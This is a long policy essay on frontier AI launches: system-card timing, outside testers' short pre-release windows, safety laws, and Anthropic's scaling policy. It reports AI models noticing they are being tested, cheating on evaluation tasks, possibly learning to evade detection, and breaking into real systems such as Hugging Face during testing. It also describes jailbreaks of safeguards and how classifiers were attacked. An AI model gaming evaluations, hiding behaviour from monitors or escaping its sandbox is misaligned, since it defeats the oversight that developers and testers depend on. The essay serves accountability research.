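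The updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had also run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

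The scores support that suspicion. When Google first launched Deep Think for Gemini 3, its extra computing power raised the ARC-AGI-2 score by about 14 points, to 45.1%. Reaching 84.6% with the same base model would have required a gain of more than 53 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so starting from that model would have required a much more ordinary gain of 7.5 points. This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because Google could also have found a far better way to use the old model.

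OpenAI's Pro versions are a clearer test of the defense, because it seems to be true of them. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a colleague (2026) originally argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks and that OpenAI had released it without any safety tests. They had noticed the pattern by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The Pro version did unusually well, and they found no published safety results to compare with theirs.

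Readers then pointed out that a Pro version appears to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and select the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. Others had already complained about missing cards for o3-pro and the Pro version of GPT-5, and OpenAI had explained that o3-pro shared its base model with o3. Mahajan and the colleague added a prominent correction, apologized for not searching harder, and narrowed their claim to the whole system being more capable than the model inside it. They had also offered to bet that OpenAI had not tested Pro internally as thoroughly as Thinking, but had no evidence for this.

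The narrower claim still matters. If a model solves a hard problem on 20% of attempts, eight independent attempts and a perfect way to recognize the right answer would raise its success rate to 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The gain would be smaller in practice because attempts resemble one another and selection makes mistakes.

The argument for OpenAI's position is that anyone with access to the Thinking model can also ask it the same question eight times. If the model is safe even when attackers do this, packaging the attempts as a product adds little danger. But a novice who receives eight laboratory protocols may not know which one works, so the selection step most helps the people a biology safeguard is meant to stop. A novice could ask the model to choose, as one reader of the post suggested, but without access to the full reasoning that OpenAI's own selection step may use.

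OpenAI has conceded that the extra computing power can matter. It tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology because GPT-5 was near the High threshold there and more attempts could raise its performance. By the same logic, the defense is good for a model far from any threshold but gets weaker as a model approaches one. OpenAI was already applying its High-level biology safeguards when it released GPT-5.2, so a separate biology test of the Pro version might not have changed much. A test of GPT-5.2 Pro's hacking ability would have been especially useful, because OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity two months later, in February 2026.

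OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explicitly covers the Pro version. It confirms that Pro is the same underlying model with parallel computing, treats the base model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and reports separate Pro tests where OpenAI thought the difference could matter. Zvi's *GPT 5.5* describes this as OpenAI's usual practice. Writing it down takes little effort and is an improvement, since readers can now see which risks OpenAI thought deserved a separate test.

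### GPT-5.2 and the code red

GPT-5.2 has the best-documented competitive pressure of any launch in these tables. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, moving people and computing power to ChatGPT and delaying advertising and other projects. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, one that had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11.

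The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the release up from a planned date later in December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Neither report shows that OpenAI cut safety work. Engineers nearly always want more time to improve a product, and a model released without those improvements may still have gone through every planned safety test.

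Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that Gemini 3 had determined the release date. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI had been building the model for months, and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red.

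That makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. OpenAI could still have moved the launch forward, since a company can release a finished model earlier than planned. The memo linked the coming model to Gemini 3, and OpenAI released it in the week the memo named. Competition probably brought the date forward by days or a few weeks, but the published accounts don't include the original schedule, which would show whether it did.

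OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking on launch day, so the rush did not delay it. Simo also highlighted better handling of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, on the same day that a new lawsuit blamed ChatGPT for a murder-suicide. These protections are visible to outsiders, and lawsuits put pressure on OpenAI to provide them. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols, but outsiders could not check this for safety work they couldn't see. She also said a code red helps define "things that can be deprioritized". Press accounts of the delayed projects named consumer products but not safety research.

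### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a placeholder draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and a fuller version on August 20, the date on Grok 4's overdue card. The framework contains an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it has said it believes. Most frameworks leave more room for interpretation.

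About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in agents than in chatbots. Programmers also depend on a coding agent's honesty, for instance when it reports that its code passed a test. But MASK mostly measures lying in conversation, and an AI developer could reasonably want a different honesty test for a coding tool. xAI should have written that exception into its framework before the launch.

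xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking later that year at 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but evidently means the rate of lying, since she places it just below the limit.) On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result was statistically indistinguishable from one over the line. xAI could have tested more, or set a safety margin.

xAI publicly set a limit for its MASK score, published a score that exceeded it, and launched anyway. This counts against the idea that companies look after whatever outsiders can see. xAI may have expected few customers to care. The Future of Life Institute did notice xAI's general record. Axios reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's July 2026 safety index, with a failing grade.

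### Promises without dates

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised at the White House to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results. xAI did not make that promise, but in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Signatories agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be open about how they assess risks. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

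Neither promise set a deadline for a card, so Google could say that a report three weeks after launch honored its commitments, although a reader of the White House text would probably have expected it sooner. OpenAI could say that the White House promise didn't cover GPT-4.1 because it was not the most powerful model available. xAI's six weeks of silence about Grok 4 is harder to defend, because the company gave the public neither results nor a date.

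### Laws with dates

Lawmakers have since added deadlines. The European Union's rules came first, through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California followed with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York with the RAISE Act.

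| Rules | In force for new models from | What the developer must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2, 2025 | A safety report to the EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A public report, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | "Before, or concurrently with" deployment |
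| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A public report with the same contents | The same |

The law firm BCLP (in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) and CSET both stress that the European process comes before release, and CSET adds that it also applies before significant updates. But the report goes to a regulator, and the Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to deal with a systemic risk. A company could therefore comply fully without publishing anything on launch day.

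SB 53 more directly requires a developer to publish the report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

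The law has no general exemption for experimental products. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, but a company would struggle to describe a free public app that way. Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends largely on computing power rather than on its rank among current models. The third defense, that a model hasn't been modified enough to need a new report, remains the strongest because each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides this. OpenAI and Google can thus largely define for themselves whether Pro or Deep Think requires a new report.

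SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Because the schedule doesn't depend on launches, a hurried release should not delay the summaries, though the public can't check whether it does.

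New York copied the timing rule almost word for word in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as aligning the state more closely with California. But developers must report accidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

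### Before and after the deadlines

The three late cards from before 2026 came 22, 23 and 42 days after launch, an average of 29. The only comparable case in the table after SB 53 took effect is Deep Think, with a disputed gap of 7 days. The gap exists only if Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or the update counted as a substantial modification, since either would have required Google to publish a report on February 12.

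The improvement began before California's law applied. OpenAI published a card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google published one with Gemini 3 Pro that November. European obligations had just begun to apply, but they did not generally require a public card. Both companies had also faced months of criticism over the gaps in the spring. OpenAI had published same-day cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 before either law applied. California's deadline therefore probably made an existing practice harder to abandon, and the other companies' known deadlines encouraged fuller paperwork. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but judged that these had "weak teeth".

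A system card published on time can still be incomplete. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to satisfy the new laws, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no such ratings in the cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. (The group's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns safeguards.) The ratings were already missing from the GPT-5.6 cards in June and July, so the crowded week in which Astra came out can't explain their absence. Anthropic, Google and Meta also released models that week (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*).

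OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published results for both models under that framework. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that a model escapes its developer's oversight. An outsider reading the card can't tell whether OpenAI made that assessment and left it out, which may have broken the publication rule, or never made one, which may have broken the separate duty to follow its own framework.

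SB 53 relies on companies to write sensible rules for themselves and on officials to check the results. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach because the technology changes quickly and governments need better evidence. But they say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Gallagher objects that the approach rewards companies for promising less, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with the law.

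The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites revenue of almost $20 billion a year for Anthropic in early 2026. At that rate, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales, so the fine alone would not deter a company that expects to gain even one day's lead by skipping a report. California can also use other laws. It sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face under unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also allow it to seek the profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

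## How long outside testers had before launch

A system card usually names the outside organizations that tested a model, but often doesn't state how long they had. A company can therefore get public credit for inviting an evaluator who had only a few days. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Of the eleven testing periods in the table below, only GPT-5's comes close. Google and xAI have reported similar or longer periods, but without naming the testers.

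### The documented periods

Most of the periods below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes the system card or the evaluator's report for them. An AI model did the research for that list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. METR separately confirms that it got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The UK institute in the table is the government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

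| Model | Released | Outside tester | Documented period | Weekdays | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | 10–15 | 50–75% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, 4 weeks from first access to launch | 15–20 | 75–100% |
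| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK institute | Under 1 week | 5 or fewer | 25% or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK institute | About 2 days, for interim results | 2 | 10% |

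The median time outside testers had before launch was five weekdays, a quarter of the 20-weekday benchmark. METR first got access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. That is 20 weekdays before launch day, counting July 10. But METR's work took three weeks, and it may have lost access after sharing preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the longest continuous access it had given any outside tester was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 weekdays.

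The UK institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20-working-day benchmark. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week to test the same model.

Outside testers had much more time before the autumn of 2024. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and GPT-4o's red teamers started about ten weeks before its text version came out. The time dropped to six days for o1-preview, and since then there has been no steady trend across the industry. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew to three weeks by August 2025, then fell to two for a smaller update. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models seems to have shrunk in 2026, but that is based on four launches. The last figure is also based on when the institute reported interim results, which may not be when it stopped testing.

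### What testers can't do in a few days

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that testers with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and standard attacks, which is often enough to find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, repeat failed ones, or build custom scaffolds. Scaffolds are the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Hurried testers are therefore likely to miss some of a model's abilities. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. With o3, METR tried only simple scaffolds and expected that more effort would raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

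A short testing period can leave a question unanswered, as it did when Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 for deception. Anthropic gave Apollo a first version of the model on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, then launched on February 5. Apollo therefore had at most eight weekdays, and it has indicated that it had less. In preliminary tests, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behavior there was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo expected that experiments to get around this problem would take "a significant amount of time", and it decided not to give a formal assessment, so Anthropic launched the model without one.

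The UK institute called its findings on Claude Fable 5 "interim results from a compressed testing window" and said it had needed to adapt its methods substantially. Within a few hours, it got around the safeguards for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could also make the model take several harmful steps in a row, though not complete a long attack. The institute's attack was still improving when it reported, so a patient attacker could probably get further.

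A short test can be enough when little has changed. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, which it had already studied at length, so it could reuse its tests and reasoning. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR checked several ways it might have underestimated the model, and none would have changed its conclusion that the risk was low. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also ties its figure of 20 business days to "substantially novel systems". Apollo needed more time because Apollo's existing tests couldn't handle a problem that Opus 4.6 presented.

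### Testing a model that is still changing

Outside testers often work on an early checkpoint. Later training can give the model new abilities or change what it refuses, and the developer may also change the filters around it. Finding a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint is a useful warning, but finding none doesn't rule one out in the released version.

According to METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI provided one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7, and confirmed on November 11 that the second was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. The results in the published report date from after the warning, except where METR says otherwise. So although METR had access for two weeks, it had only about two days to produce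 new results for the draft.

Safeguards can also change after outsiders test them. The UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the launch version blocked every verified severe jailbreak. But the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

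Charnock and colleagues note that if testing starts before a model is finished, the model may change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to what customers get. Testing only the final version would solve this but delay each launch by four weeks, which is also the time between the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A company could still release models at the same pace, because it could train the next one during the wait, but a rival that skipped the wait would gain those four weeks.

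### Days instead of months

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article, says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testing GPT-4 had taken six months, and that the sources attributed the shorter tests to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources were anonymous, and they published no message or schedule to support this explanation.

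The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the fall in testing time because it sets OpenAI's whole six-month effort to make GPT-4 safer against the "days" that particular testers had. Nobody has published how long any one outside tester had with GPT-4 before launch. "Days" also poorly describes METR's work on o3, which lasted at least twice as long as its work on o1-preview. The eight sources may still have been right about their own teams, since OpenAI had already squeezed its internal catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into a week.

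The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had not kept a promise to test for misuse by training versions of its models on expert data, for example in biology, to see how much harm a skilled user could do with them. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, the newspaper said. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

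Automation saves time, but people still have to interpret unusual results. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and judged that 14 were real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It considered neither figure reliable and based its conclusions partly on other test scores from OpenAI. Automation is therefore a fairly good answer to the complaint about familiar tests, but not to the complaint that testers lack time to investigate new behavior.

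The complaints had broadened by July 2026. Some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

### Other reasons for short periods

In the table, outside testing was not consistently shorter for launches close to a rival's, as it should have been if release competition determined its length. Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex and had one of the shortest documented testing periods, but GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1 and had the longest. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out one day after Gemini 3 Pro, and METR still had two weeks to test it. This comparison couldn't detect whether competition shortens testing at every launch, regardless of how close a rival's release is.

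Computing costs also limit testing. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for each attempt at a task, so one attempt at each of METR's 170 tasks could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. A tester with a strict usage limit might learn less in three weeks than it could in one week without the limit, so the number of days only roughly measures how much testing took place. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it limits testers' usage, but less strictly than customers'.

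The risk of leaks also gives companies a reason to keep access short. Charnock and colleagues note that testers with deep access could leak valuable details, and that those who work with several developers might carry knowledge from one to another. Staff also have to supervise the testers. A company can reduce the risk of leaks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person. But a leak would hurt it more when rivals are close behind, so competition could shorten outside testing even at a company in no hurry to launch.

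Evaluators can't insist on more time because they depend on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing periods and limited access to that dependence.

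The voluntary EU Code gives evaluators some support, but even signatories can do less in some cases. They can go without outside evaluators if a model is already proven comparably safe or if they can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. The Code also describes 20 business days as suitable for "most" risks and methods, so a shorter period isn't automatically a breach.

In the most extreme case, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without letting the UK institute test it first, though American organizations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also reported the refusal. Anthropic had not explained the refusal when ITPro's article appeared. In June the US government had temporarily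 barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, so export policy is at least as likely a reason as haste. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The undisclosed testing periods could change the pattern in the table. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* praises the depth of testing that OpenAI allowed but doesn't give its length, and neither does METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published no reports on individual models between November 2025 and June 2026, perhaps because it spent part of that time reviewing several companies' internal models. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google put its longest outside test at three to five weeks and xAI at more than five. xAI's answer, which amounts to more than 25 business days, conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' finding that no frontier company appeared to have allowed more than 20. Outsiders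 can't check xAI's answer because the company didn't name its testers. Testers may be more likely to mention a period when it was too short, which would make testing periods look shorter than they usually were. Companies may leave out the periods that embarrass them, which would have the opposite effect.

### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outsiders should start testing while a model is still in training. He wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" because a misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, before any launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, so a longer test before the public launch would not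 have protected OpenAI during that internal use.

METR's reports also support earlier testing. In its GPT-5 report, METR wrote that developers would ideally assess the risks of further development before or during training. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, it warned that future models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

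Earlier testing would also conflict less with launch dates. Testers could spend their 20 business days building and running experiments while training continued, then repeat the important ones on the final model. Apollo might have been able to develop its missing experiments for Opus 4.6 this way. However, more outsiders would know about unreleased models, and early results would become outdated as training went on. Companies would still need a final check of the safeguards before launch, as GPT-5.5 showed, but testers who already had their tools ready could do it faster.

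Companies have begun to run some of their own checks earlier. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that review did not catch the most worrying behavior, which appeared only later, when Anthropic was monitoring the model's internal use.

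## What Anthropic's scaling policy got built and what it dropped

Outside testers get only as much time as a company gives them. A safety framework can protect safety work more firmly by making the company's launches wait for it. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy pushed Anthropic to build one safeguard that customers can see and one they can't. But Anthropic narrowed the policy in May 2025 and again in February 2026, both times dropping promises about protecting its model weights, which outsiders can hardly check.

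### Thresholds, safeguards and a pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model crossed a capability threshold, it would have a matching set of safeguards ready before going further. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 applied to a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

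ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't meet both in time. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "forcing function". When a launch requires a safeguard, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to help finish the safeguard.

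The best inside evidence on whether this worked is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and led the 2026 revision. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He therefore had reason to defend the company, but also to describe the old policy as flawed, since he had spent a year trying to replace it. His account is more credible where it serves neither purpose.

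He writes that the policies were supposed to work through embarrassment, because a company would try hard to avoid falling short of a standard it had publicly linked to safe development. He says bringing about a voluntary pause was never their main purpose.

### Level 3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed it.

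By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

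Anthropic put expensive safeguards in place before it had proof that they were necessary, when it could have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait. This is consistent with sincere concern about the risk.

### Filters for weapons requests

The main new misuse safeguard was a set of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the method. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about acceptable content that allows ordinary chemistry homework, for example, but not instructions for a nerve agent. They used a language model to generate many sample requests and answers from these rules, some translated or disguised in ways that attackers use, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. An attacker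 has to get past both classifiers and the main model's own refusals.

In the main trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks, compared with 86% for a model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic later reported a design that needs only about 1% more computing power. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

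Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of resistance without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The classifiers also needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into the production systems and keep them cheap and fast to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. According to Karnofsky, a goal like this usually fails because only some people prioritize it.

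There is no good comparison to test Karnofsky's claim. OpenAI also put biology classifiers in place in the summer of 2025, but it did so under its own framework, so its case doesn't show what a lab without such a policy would have done. Karnofsky's account is more convincing because he says he is "pretty uncertain" whether the classifiers deserved all the effort that went into them, when it would have been easier to present them as a plain success.

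A commenter on his post doubts that they achieved much, guessing that a determined attacker can jailbreak any current model in about ten hours. That would be a minor inconvenience to someone spending months on a weapon. The commenter admits to thinking about the question for only about five hours, and the novices that ASL-3 is meant to stop may be unable to do what takes an expert ten hours.

The classifiers are a visible safety feature, but not one that wins customers, since a biologist who keeps getting blocked may switch to a competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the biological filters among the safety measures that lost the company business. If Anthropic meant the filters as a signal, it was more likely aimed at officials, recruits and critics than at customers.

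In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons to be less favorable. The filters had kept blocking customers' requests throughout that period, and nobody outside the company could have told from those blocks that part of the coverage was missing.

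### Limits on outgoing data

ASL-3 also produced egress bandwidth controls, a safeguard that customers never see. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. They rely on the weights being much larger than the text that a model sends to its users.

As an invented example, suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. At about four bytes per token, the limited connection could still send customers up to 250,000 tokens per second. The thief could compress the weights, perhaps to a quarter of their size with some loss of quality, but would still need almost three days.

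The limits inconvenience Anthropic's researchers, who also need to move large files. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described the limits as preliminary and said it would tighten them. They were among more than 100 security controls, which also included a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

Anthropic shipped this hidden work with a major launch, which counts against the idea that a company under pressure builds only what outsiders notice. Anthropic got some credit by announcing the controls, but outsiders can't check how low the limits are or how many exceptions exist.

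Karnofsky considers the controls a reasonable bet, though he has doubts about the wider security effort. In practice, ASL-3 security meant concentrating on a few measures that seemed especially promising. He worries that Anthropic may therefore have underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all kinds of threats and aren't specific to model weights. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker who neglects unrewarded tasks, except that the public could see neither the favored nor the neglected work. Some of the work became important inside the company because the policy named it.

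Later events give Karnofsky's worry some support. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" and flaws in the models' behavior for incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment run by another company let the models reach the internet. Checking such settings is the kind of ordinary work Karnofsky had in mind, but nothing in Anthropic's account shows that weight security had taken staff away from it.

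### What the security standard lost on May 14

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before Opus 4 came out. The previous version listed the company's own employees among the attackers the standard had to stop. Version 2.2 of the scaling policy, effective May 14, 2025, still required protection against "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The revised standard also excluded insiders compromised by a state, although the earlier version had already excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company, including through its staff. So the standard no longer covered theft by employees who work with the weights or could ask to. Those employees may be a large share of the technical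 staff, since people who train models or experiment on them need such systems.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened a safety requirement just before having to meet it. He welcomed the new protections but argued that a safety policy loses its purpose if the company can relax requirements when they become inconvenient.

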